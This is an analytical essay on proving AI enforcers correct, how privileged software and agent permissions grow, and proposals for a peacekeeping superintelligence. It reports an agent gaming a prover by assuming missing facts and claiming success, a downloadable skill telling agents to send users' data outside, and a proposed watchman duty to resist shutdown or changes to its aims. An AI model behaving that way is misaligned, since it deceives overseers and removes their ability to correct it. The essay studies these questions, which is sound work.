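In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reported the use of AI agents to verify all of xv6, a small teaching kernel from MIT that was not designed for verification. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of the kernel. seL4's original proof had 23 per line of C. The agents wrote the proofs, while people designed the overall method, worked closely on the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6.

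Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an even larger project, in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Either length is too much for anyone to read, but the proofs don't need to be read if the proof checker works.

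### What the proofs missed

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it with an automatic prover. The software includes encryption, secure network connections and a messaging program, and a person wrote 1,800 of its 77,700 lines of code. The agents completed work on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, with roughly six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for the same work. Philipp concludes that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand, but this rests on a single comparison.

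The prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check, but most of them had little to do with the software's purpose. A few components, including the standard encryption method AES, have been proved to compute the right result. For most of the others, the proof shows only that the program won't make certain basic errors, such as reading outside its own memory.

Some serious defects got through:

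- FrodoKEM has several versions. The agents' code packed the message correctly for the smallest one but incorrectly for the larger ones. Published test examples revealed the mistake.
- In SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, an agent swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. The connection seemed to start normally, and then the first encrypted message failed when Philipp's program talked to a standard one. No specification had stated the right order.

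An agent also cheated when it couldn't complete a proof. It told the prover to assume the missing facts and then reported success. Philipp banned this, but the agent later excluded code from the proof in many places. He couldn't ban that entirely, because some code has to be outside the proof.

The tools around a proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a programmer ran a verified compression program on many unusual inputs and found a memory error. The error was in the supporting software of Lean, the proof system used to verify the program, which the proof didn't cover.

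Lean's proof checker also had flaws, which its developers dealt with in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision. The old checker had to check this proof, so trusting the new checker still partly depends on trusting the old one. Users can now run a proof through several different checkers, which are unlikely to all contain the same mistake.

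### Whether a large enforcer is now safe

The estimate of 100 million person-years to verify a system as large as Linux was based on people writing the proofs. If agents can write them, the effort required may soon stop being a strong reason to keep an enforcer small. The length of the specification will remain a strong reason, because somebody has to read it and judge whether it matches what the firm intended.

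seL4's abstract specification had about 4,900 lines in 2009, a little over half the length of its C code. At the same ratio, a 26-million-line system would have a specification of nearly 15 million lines. The ratio will vary between systems, but even much smaller specifications are hard to read. The tasks in VeruSAGE needed an average of 50 lines of proof and came with 496 lines of specification. For one system, the average specification was 2,037 lines.

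Proving a short theorem about a long specification can reduce the reading. Someone who wants to know whether the email agent can alter the ledger can read the policy and the integrity theorem, and skip most of how seL4 works. But a short theorem covers only what it mentions. The final theorem about xv6 concerns what appears on the screen, for example that the command "echo hello world" can print only "hello world" unless something goes wrong. A firm couldn't use it to find out whether one agent could learn another's secrets.

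Another way is to derive the specification automatically. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a project that turns existing tests of open-source libraries into specifications. The resulting proof covers only the order of calls in the original test, so it may not cover a program that uses the library differently. An AI could write the specification instead, but if it also writes the code, it may repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

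Suppose an agent writes a payment gate and proves that no payment goes out without an approval. If the gate's specification accepts an approval from any agent, the payment agent can approve its own payments. An attentive reader would notice this in a one-page specification but could easily miss it among thousands of lines about invoices, disputes and deadlines.

A proof also does nothing to limit the enforcer's power, which is the other reason for a small core.

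### When the enforcer is a trained model

Suppose P is the set of permitted traces, h is what has happened so far, and a is the next action. The specification of a simple monitor is

Allow(h, a) = yes if and only if h followed by a is in P.

The designer of a payment gate can write down P. For a model that has to recognise dishonest invoices, P would need an exact definition of dishonesty that covers every possible email and document. If anybody had such a definition, ordinary code could probably detect those invoices.

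It is just as hard to specify that the model enforces *only* these rules. A model that explains its refusals could use the explanations to steer the agents' work without refusing any permitted action. The specification would have to distinguish explaining from steering to exclude this. Researchers can prove some narrow facts about neural networks, such as that no tiny change to a particular picture will alter the label a network gives it, but no comparable specification exists for staying within a remit.

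A designer can avoid part of the problem by limiting the model to blocking payments that have already passed the fixed checks. A proof about the surrounding code can then show that the model never authorises a forbidden payment, though the model could still block every invoice from one supplier.

Evidence about the model's own judgement has to come from training experiments, which show that the effects of training can spread much further than its designers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples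 asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same.

The effects of training can also generalize too little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better and brought misbehaviour on the test close to zero. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts.

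An enforcer would need training that avoids both problems. Its restraint should carry over to disputes nobody thought of, but its habit of overruling other agents should not extend to matters outside the rules. Both experiments suggest that a model learns from the apparent reason for an action as well as from the action itself, which may be a good argument for teaching an enforcer why its remit is narrow. However, neither experiment gave a model authority over other agents and tested whether it kept to a fixed list of duties.

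### The case for provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that the only way to control AI far beyond human ability is to require a proof that it meets human specifications, rather than rely on training. Even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible, so a valid proof would constrain it as much as it constrains a simple program.

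Their plan relies on proofs that can be very hard to find but easy to check. A powerful, untrusted AI could write both a program and its proof, and a small, trusted checker would reject the program if the proof was wrong. For tasks that need machine learning, they hope researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They also want hardware that runs only code that has the required proof.

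Recent progress has made the proof-finding part of the plan much more plausible than it was in 2023. Agents have now helped to verify a whole kernel, and nobody had to trust them because a checker checked the proofs. Turning a large language model into readable code is still far from possible, and without it the plan can't cover an enforcer that judges invoices or threats.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful would require an accurate model of how its products affect the human body. No such model exists, and a more capable prover can't make up for the missing knowledge.

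This objection is convincing against broad promises such as "causes no harm", but weaker against narrow ones. People could prove that the synthesiser's software refuses every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, just as a payment gate refuses every account that isn't on the supplier list. Such a proof would not cover a new virus that isn't on the list.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) offers a middle position. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. This makes the assumptions explicit, as they are in the seL4 team's work. But seL4's model only has to describe a processor and its memory, while a peacekeeper's would have to describe armies,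 governments and the people who run them.

Dickson also points out that a proof doesn't show that a particular machine is the one it describes. A firm can buy its own computer and install the verified kernel itself, but a state that had to trust somebody else's enforcer would need to inspect the hardware repeatedly, because someone could replace a chip after the first inspection.

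## Why enforcers and their permissions grow

A proof about an enforcer covers only one version of it, and people keep changing software after installing it. They can add code to the enforcer, give it new duties, or widen the permissions of the agents under it. In the accounts office, the payment gate might get a faster but longer program, start checking invoices for tax errors, or let the payment agent pay any account instead of only those on the supplier list. These changes have different causes, and preventing one may not prevent the others. For example, the gate's code could stay at 200 lines for ten years while the supplier list grows from thirty accounts to three thousand.

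### Moving code into the kernel

When Microsoft designed Windows NT in the early 1990s, it put the software that draws windows and text in a separate process outside the kernel, the privileged part of the system. To draw something, a program had to send that process a request and wait. In version 4.0, released in 1996, Microsoft moved this software into the kernel. The display and printer drivers moved with it, according to Microsoft's documentation.

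The main reason was speed. *Performance and Memory*, a page from Microsoft's guide to the new version, reports that the time for a call to the graphics software on a 90-megahertz Pentium fell from at least 70 microseconds to 4 or 5. It also reports that graphics-heavy programs, such as PowerPoint, ran 15% to 20% faster. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* also lists lower memory use and a simpler design among the benefits. But the old arrangement was unusually slow. At L4's typical 500 to 800 clock cycles, a round trip on the same processor would take about six to nine microseconds, so faster messages might have saved most of the time without moving anything.

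The kernel now had to interpret fonts, which often arrive in documents from strangers. In 2011 the spying program Duqu took over computers through a Word document with a malicious font, because the code that read the font ran with full privilege. Display drivers also caused many crashes. Microsoft's *Windows Vista Display Driver Model* lists fewer crashes as a primary goal of Vista. Released about ten years after NT 4.0, Vista moved most of the display drivers' code back out of the kernel. Windows 10 later moved font handling out too.

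Convenience has probably done more than speed to enlarge Linux. Tom's Hardware's *Linux was announced by Linus Torvalds 35 years ago today* puts the first version at about 10,000 lines, roughly the size of seL4 today. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that the source code passed 20 million lines in mid-2015 and 40 million less than ten years later. By 1 November 2026 it had 41.6 million, about 10 million of them blank lines and comments, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). That count is slightly too low because the usual counting tool misses about two million lines of hardware descriptions, as sk found in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*.

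More than half of the Linux kernel's code is drivers. The driver for AMD graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines, more than 600 times as many as seL4. Manufacturers want their drivers in the main source because the kernel's internal interfaces change often, and whoever changes one also updates the drivers there that use it. A company that keeps its driver elsewhere has to update it itself. Linux loads only the drivers a computer needs, so no computer runs all 40 million lines, but each loaded driver runs with full privilege.

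Linux developers removed more than 140,000 lines of code for obsolete hardware in version 7.1, but the first test release of 7.2 was about 563,000 lines longer than 7.1.

AI is now removing one limit on growth, the effort of writing code. Linux maintainers accept new features during a short period before each new version. They used to take in at most 13,000 to 14,000 changes in that period, but for version 7.4 they took in 19,671. In *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, Wallen reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, mostly credits AI, though he thinks some developers hurried because they expect the project to support this version for longer than usual. Torvalds welcomed the extra work because it arrived during the period for new features instead of as late fixes. But AI tools also find record numbers of vulnerabilities, and in *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*,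 Wallen describes developers who can't keep up. People still have to decide what belongs in the kernel, and they have less time for each decision.

### New duties for a privileged program

Every payment passes through the payment gate, so the gate is an easy place to add any task that involves payments. The tax adviser wants it to record a category for each payment, the owner wants a monthly report on spending, and the sales team wants an alert whenever a client gets a refund. Each addition takes less work than building a separate program that would also need access to the bank.

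A small part of Linux grew in a similar way. In 1993 Steven McCanne and Van Jacobson described the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which let people give a kernel short programs for choosing which network packets to copy to a monitoring tool. Linux developers adopted the idea and in 2014 extended it as eBPF, which now lets people load small programs into a running kernel for many other purposes.

| Year | What Linux users could newly do with BPF or eBPF |
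|---|---|
| 1997 | Choose network packets to inspect |
| 2012 | Restrict which kernel calls a program may make |
| 2015 | Measure what the kernel and other programs are doing |
| 2016 | Handle network traffic before the rest of the kernel processes it |
| 2020 | Allow or refuse actions under a security policy |
| 2024 | Choose which program runs next |

Before an eBPF program runs, a checker in the kernel called the *verifier* must establish that the program will finish and use only the memory it is allowed to. This makes eBPF much safer than loading ordinary code into the kernel. But people wanted longer programs with loops, so developers kept extending the verifier. In 2019 they raised the limit for privileged users from 4,096 instructions to a million. At the 2020 hacking contest Pwn2Own, Manfred Paul used an error in the verifier's arithmetic to get full control of a Linux computer from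 an ordinary account. Most versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

Security companies also want their products in the kernel. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, explains that a program there runs faster and can see and control more than an ordinary program. One such product is Falcon, which CrowdStrike sells to detect attacks on Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that needed 21 pieces of data, but Falcon's code supplied a list of only 20. Falcon tried to read the 21st from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

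CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then the rules had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they started, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

Microsoft had let other companies' security products into the Windows kernel partly for regulatory reasons. A spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that a 2009 understanding with the European Commission required Microsoft to give rival security products the same access as its own. Once one company's product has privileged access, competitors can argue that their products need it too.

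SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout* reported that after the failure, Microsoft met with security companies and promised new ways for their products to work "outside of kernel mode". In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview, due to begin that July, that would let selected companies' antivirus software run like any other application. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* presents the preview as a response to the CrowdStrike failure. The companies also had to agree to release updates gradually and watch for problems, according to SecurityWeek.

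Moving security software out of the kernel limits the damage from a crash, because Windows can restart an ordinary program without restarting the computer. But an antivirus program outside the kernel may still have the authority to delete files and stop other programs, and a bad rule could make it do both on millions of machines.

### Why people grant too much

When an enforcer refuses by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, complaints reveal its mistakes. Each complaint leads to another permission, so the list grows. Permissions that people don't need stay on the list because nobody complains about them.

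Linux developers found this out when they divided the power of the administrator's account, *root*, which can do anything on the machine, into separate privileges. They did this so that a program that sets the clock, for example, would no longer need the power to read every file. (Linux calls these privileges "capabilities", but they differ from seL4's capabilities.) There are now about 40, and whenever developers add a privileged function, they have to decide which of them it requires. Creating a new one is troublesome, so they have often chosen a vague existing one called CAP_SYS_ADMIN. In 2012 the programmer Michael Kerrisk called it "the new root" after finding that it accounted for more than a third of all the places in the source code that used these privileges.

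The official Linux manual now tells kernel developers to avoid requiring CAP_SYS_ADMIN if they can. In 2020 kernel developers created separate privileges for using eBPF and for measuring performance, both of which had required CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Programs with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can still do both, because removing those powers would have broken existing software. The change therefore helps only programs whose developers switch to the new privileges.

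Android had the same problem when app developers chose their own permissions. At the time, developers had to list every permission their app needed, and users had to accept the whole list to install it. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt et al., 2011) examined 940 apps and found that about a third asked for permissions they didn't use. More than half of these asked for only one too many, so most of the developers seem to have been trying to request the right permissions. The official documentation gave the required permissions for 78 functions, but the paper identified 1,259 functions that needed a permission. Some developers had copied incorrect advice from websites, and others had guessed what a permission did from its name.

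When narrow permissions take too much work, people may stop using them. Java's Security Manager, which dates from the 1990s, could limit what each part of a program was allowed to do. To use it, a developer had to work out every permission that the application and all its libraries needed, and a change to one library could make the list wrong. Few developers did this, but Java's maintainers still had to keep permission checks in more than a thousand functions. They permanently disabled the Security Manager in Java 24, released in March 2025.

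But the Security Manager had protected some of the people who did use it. In December 2021, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common Java library, to run their own code on other people's servers. Elastic reported that the Security Manager prevented this in recent versions of its search engine, Elasticsearch. A few careful users lost this defence because most developers had found it too hard to use.

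Knowing the theory may not be enough to use capabilities correctly. CHERI is a processor design that turns every memory pointer into a capability, so a program can use only the memory that each pointer covers. In *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) asked nine programmers to adapt an 89-line program to CHERI. All nine had read the introductory guides and could explain what a capability was. The task required changing the types of five variables, but only six of them managed it. Some made changes at random until a warning disappeared, and one changed every variable of a certain type.

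The compiler sets the limits on each pointer, so the participants weren't deciding how much access to grant. The study is evidence that capabilities are confusing to work with, but not that programmers grant too much access. Nine people in a laboratory are also too few to estimate how common such mistakes are. But if programmers who understand capabilities make random changes until a warning goes away, people who write permissions for AI agents will probably be tempted to do something similar when an action is refused, and allowing everything is the easiest way to stop the refusals.

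### AI agents with too much access

Recent measurements have found that many AI agents have more access than they need. Many agents reach databases through small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the access that the instructions for 254 of these programs told users to grant with the operations in the programs' code. For 207 of them (81.5%), the instructions called for more access than the code needed. The instructions for 47 programs called for full control of the database, though 31 of those programs only read data or added new entries. One program read three tables, and its instructions recommended a superuser account.

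These figures rely on what was visible in the code. Some programs pass along whatever database command the agent writes, so they may need more access than is apparent from their own code. That may explain some of the 207 cases, but it doesn't explain using a superuser account to read three tables.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined *skills*, packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new task. It counted a skill as over-privileged if the skill did something that the user's request didn't authorise or that the task didn't need. One skill, advertised as a way to chart the user's working hours, also contained instructions for the agent to collect details of the user's computer and its command history, and to send information to an outside account.

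By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) were over-privileged. The rate is much lower than the 81.5% for database programs, mainly because Ma and colleagues counted access that a program requested, even if it never used it, while Wu and colleagues counted only actions that skills took in tests. The second count can therefore miss excess access, which an agent can hold for months without anything going wrong.

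Permissions also build up over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agent tools, describes tools that request more permissions as they gain features and keep them after the features are gone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, give it more autonomy as they gain experience, and that new users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions.

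Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more recent figures. Users approved 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About half of active users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

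A high approval rate is not a problem if nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. While each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, Anthropic replaced one of the requests with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may underestimate how often ordinary users would refuse. But the fall during a session suggests that asking people more often makes each answer less useful.

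Anthropic's remedy is to have a model judge each action, and the model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It also ignores the user's broadest rules. This probably makes most users safer, though Anthropic was testing its own product. But users had granted overly broad permissions because narrow ones were tiresome, and the solution gave the enforcer a new duty, so users now also have to trust a language model.

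AI could instead reduce the work of writing narrow permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for granting access by job role because nobody could rewrite an employee's permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the permissions at that moment. The software could also learn from a user's past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted users' choices with 94.4% accuracy when it was confident, and 66.9% for users with no history. But its user study also found that people grant agents too much access, so a model that copied their decisions perfectly would also grant too much.

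### What has held growth back

If a kernel's developers fix its interface and refuse to add new calls, anyone who wants a new function has to build it outside the kernel. This is partly how L4 kernels stayed small. But programmers then have to work around whatever the designers failed to foresee, and the designers can't easily remove a bad feature once programs depend on it. Linux's developers keep a strict promise not to break existing programs, which protects users but also preserves old code.

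The interface also has to consist of specific functions. Linux has one call, ioctl, through which drivers can offer any commands they like. They now offer thousands, so the call's powers have grown even though its name and form have hardly changed. A tool that lets an agent send any command to a database has the same weakness. A fixed list of powers wouldn't limit an enforcer either if it included "take other necessary measures".

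Ma and colleagues use a system outside the database program to limit what the program can do. When a firm installs a program, the system assigns it one of three levels: reading, changing data, or full administration. It then blocks commands above that level, even if the program's password would allow them. This adds 28 microseconds to an average query and reduces the typical number of queries per second by 13.6%. The checks take little computation because there are only three levels, but a program at the reading level can still read every table its password lets it access.

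Re-verifying seL4 took so much work that its developers had a good reason to refuse additions. As a result, users waited a long time for some functions or used versions that the proofs didn't cover. As AI agents take over the proof work, users will get verified functions sooner, but the developers will lose their best excuse for refusing additions. Proving that a new function works as specified doesn't show that it belongs in the enforcer.

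In Alhindi's accounts office on seL4, permissions are fixed before the system starts. No agent can talk anyone into granting it more while the system is running, but every new permission requires a restart. Designers who can't add permissions later may also be tempted to grant too many at the start, including any that might be useful. Partly for this reason, Android switched in 2015 to asking users for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, which gives users more control but also more requests to approve.

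A permission with an expiry date ends even if nobody remembers to remove it. Android, for example, withdraws permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for several months. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of apps on the code-hosting site GitHub, which can receive access that lasts for one hour and covers only named projects. Shorter periods would require a way to cancel access immediately or a program that checks every request, so tighter limits can mean more code in the enforcer.

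Permissions that expire can interrupt a long job, and people have to renew them repeatedly. If they renew as automatically as Claude Code's users approve requests, the expiry date achieves little. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also warns that individually reasonable additions can add up to far too much access, so somebody has to review the total from time to time.

Governments have had mixed results with expiry dates. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two until 2020, when they lapsed.

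### Growth after a crisis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that the US government grew in a similar way. During a war or a depression, people demand that the government act, and it takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives some of them up but keeps more power than it would have had without the crisis, because officials and businesses now have a stake in the new arrangements and the public has got used to them. The next crisis then starts from a higher level, so the process works like a ratchet.

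Economists disagree about how much of the growth this explains. US federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to above 40% during the Second World War, then fell to less than 12% by 1948, which looks like an almost complete reversal. Higgs replies that spending is a poor measure of government power. For example, employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the war.

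Evidence from other countries also casts doubt on the crisis explanation. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors. Longer lives, rising incomes and voters' demand for pensions and health care may explain more of the long-term growth than crises do. Statistical tests for permanent jumps in spending after wars have given mixed results. Crises are probably one cause among several, and they may affect particular government powers more than the total size of government.

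Software doesn't always follow the ratchet. Microsoft moved display drivers out of the kernel after years of crashes, and started to do the same with security products after the CrowdStrike failure. In both cases the privileged software had caused the damage, so people wanted less of it in the kernel. Higgs's crises are mostly problems that people expect a government to deal with, so they create demand for more power. In the office, the owner would want a simpler payment gate if a bug in it stopped everyone's wages, but a more powerful one if the gate let through a false invoice.

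A carefully verified enforcer will rarely cause a failure itself. But if its duties are narrow, it will regularly let through harm it was never meant to stop. Most of the crises around it will then be the kind that leads people to ask for a stronger enforcer.

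## Proposals for a superintelligence that only keeps the peace

Nobody could switch off a peacekeeping superintelligence that was stronger than every army, so anyone who proposes one has to decide its duties in advance. People who have made such proposals over the past 25 years agree that the AI should prevent catastrophes and leave most other decisions to humans, but they differ about what else it should do and who could change its rules.

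### Nozick's minimal state

The name "night-watchman" comes from political philosophy. The German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle used it in 1862 to mock liberals who wanted the state to do little except guard property. The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended such a state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His minimal state protects people against violence, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts. It doesn't help the poor, because Nozick thought that taxing some people to benefit others violated the rights of those taxed.

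Nozick also tried to explain how a state could get its monopoly on force without violating anyone's rights. He imagines people with no government who pay private agencies to protect them. Eventually one agency dominates each territory. A few people still prefer to enforce their own rights, and the agency's clients fear that these people will punish the innocent. Nozick argues that the agency may forbid them to enforce their own rights but has to compensate them, most simply by protecting them as well. It then protects everyone in its territory and has become a state.

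A peacekeeping superintelligence would also forbid others to use force, but one or two governments would probably build it, and everyone else would have to live under it. Nozick's theory describes the job quite well, but it doesn't justify giving the job to an AI that came about this way.

### Sysop, the AI Nanny and security services

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a *Sysop*, a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an error message, like a program that attempts an illegal operation.

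Yudkowsky had two worries about a future in which every community has its own superintelligence and its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressive community could conquer the others, and with enough communities, one will eventually be aggressive. If defence is easier, a cruel community could torture trillions of minds within its borders and nobody could stop it. A Sysop beneath all the communities would prevent both.

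But the Sysop would also carry out any request that didn't break the rules, including someone's request to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky left the decision to create a Sysop to an earlier AI, which would already be acting as a ruler by making that decision. That AI would work out whether one system or many independent civilisations would have better results. He thought it could also assess objections such as "No one entity can be trusted with power", which he considered factual claims.

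Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a temporary guardian. The AI Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create greater intelligence safely, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, it would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

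The Nanny would also help abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of food and housing. This takes it well beyond a minimal state, since an AI that has to end shortages must judge what farms and factories should produce. Goertzel admits that the idea is odious, but he compares it with government, which he also considers odious and necessary. He replies only "Oops" when he imagines someone finding a fatal flaw just after the Nanny starts work.

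Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that the job needs a single AI agent. He expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, and some of these could provide impartial security by blocking physical attacks whoever attempts them. He outlines four steps:

1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defences, in simulations that deliberately favour the attackers.
2. People deploy the best defences before anyone needs them, with more resources than the simulations called for.
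3. Surveillance establishes an upper limit on what each untrustworthy actor could physically do.
4. The security services keep enough strength to stop the worst that those actors could attempt.

The surveillance in this plan measures physical capacity, which is easier to observe than intentions. For example, counting a country's missiles is easier than finding out whether it plans to fire them. Drexler cites seL4 as evidence that some software can resist even a superintelligent hacker. But he doesn't say who would command the services or decide what counts as an attack, and he accepts that his sketch leaves some of the questions it raises unexplored.

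Drexler gives three reasons not to rely on one powerful AI that takes control and pursues human values. Nobody can define those values in a way most people would accept, nobody would trust a system to pursue them for the whole world, and powerful countries might attack before the AI could take control. A night-watchman AI avoids the first problem by leaving most values out of its instructions, but it still has to deal with the other two.

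### A night-watchman for Earth

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is a blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) by an AI alignment researcher who had spent a week visiting Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The researcher later learned that Drexler and Dalrymple had discussed a very similar idea in 2022 under almost the same name.

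The post imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, with a growing risk of war. In this scenario, people expect AI to go from helping with human decisions to surpassing everyone within a year or two, and researchers have basically learned how to build AIs they can trust. The two countries could then agree to build one superintelligence together, limited to keeping the peace, though its list of duties is longer than that suggests.

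| Duty | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large-scale aggression | Prevent one country from invading another | Peacekeeping |
| Stop mass killing | Prevent a genocide or the release of an engineered virus | Peacekeeping |
| Watch the world | Detect preparations for an attack | Staying able to keep the peace |
| Control rival superintelligences | Block or audit the training of powerful AIs | Staying able to keep the peace |
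| Improve itself | Build a stronger version, perhaps with money it has earned | Staying able to keep the peace |
| Protect itself | Resist shutdown or changes to its aims, except by an agreed procedure | Staying able to keep the peace |
| Police claims to space | Stop a country from colonising a large part of the universe | Addition |
| Prevent lock-in | Stop a government from using AI to make its rule permanent | Addition |
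| Police negotiations | Stop a country from extorting a treaty | Addition |

The watchman's peacekeeping duties would be fairly narrow. It would leave ordinary murders and small disputes to national governments, as an operating system's kernel leaves programs to handle their own internal errors.

The watchman's duties to protect its own ability to do its job have no such natural limit. A new chip factory, an encrypted network or a political movement that wants to shut the watchman down could one day weaken it. It would have to decide how much of a threat to tolerate, and a cautious watchman might restrict a lot of peaceful activity without exceeding its instructions. The night-watchman post proposes that the watchman keep improving itself so that it can safely let other people build stronger AIs too, which would reduce the burden on AI research.

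The additions are meant to avoid losing much of the value of the long-term future, as well as to prevent catastrophes. The post gives the example of a hypothetical deal in 1700 in which England gives the other major powers its claims in Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside Earth. The other powers' signatories couldn't have known what they were giving up, and they didn't speak for future generations. A country that bought up much of the universe today would be taking a similar advantage, so the watchman should stop it from sending probes to claim it.

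A commenter objected that nobody would now respect such a treaty. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands they were discovering, and most of the world ignored the agreement. The objection is good against a claim made only on paper, but weaker if the country's probes have already arrived and can defend themselves.

Policing negotiations is the most doubtful addition. The post's example is the United States threatening to produce drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A rule against such threats has the same problem as a rule against blackmail, and commenters doubted that countries would give up the leverage they use in most bargaining.

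Which duties pass Liedtke's test for a kernel depends on what the watchman is for. If it has to preserve humanity's chance of a great future, all the additions may be necessary, and so may many others. If it only has to prevent mass killing, it has far fewer reasons to interfere and can leave extortion and space claims alone unless they lead to violence.

### Power in place of hardware

The processor gives a kernel complete mediation, so the kernel doesn't have to watch for programs that are building a rival kernel, or become more capable as programs do. The watchman has no such hardware, so it would have to detect preparations for an invasion and be strong enough to stop it. In the post's example, Russia prepares to invade Poland and the watchman warns it that the attack will fail. If Russia goes ahead, the watchman destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

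Keeping the peace is much harder than the job of an operating system's kernel, which receives each program's exact request and can refuse it before anything happens. A superintelligence would have to infer a country's plans from troop movements and messages, and it might mistake an exercise for an invasion. If it waited until it was certain, the attack might already have begun. It would also need an enormous advantage in technology to destroy an army's weapons without hurting the soldiers.

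The watchman would keep control only while it was stronger than every other AI. A country that secretly built a stronger one could ignore all the rules. The watchman would therefore have to supervise AI research everywhere and keep improving itself. But each improvement would produce a new system, and a proof about the old version wouldn't cover it.

The night-watchman post also considers a watchman that relies on diplomacy, in case countries refuse to give it enough force. Countries would find this easier to accept, and it might prevent some wars, especially those that start from a misunderstanding. But it couldn't stop a government determined to fight, so it would be advising governments rather than enforcing rules.

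### A watchman for every colony

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea to settlements around other stars. It takes up a suggestion that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a watchman, so that the colony can't seize resources that belong to others. The suggestion comes from a supplement on governing space to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario's argument is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

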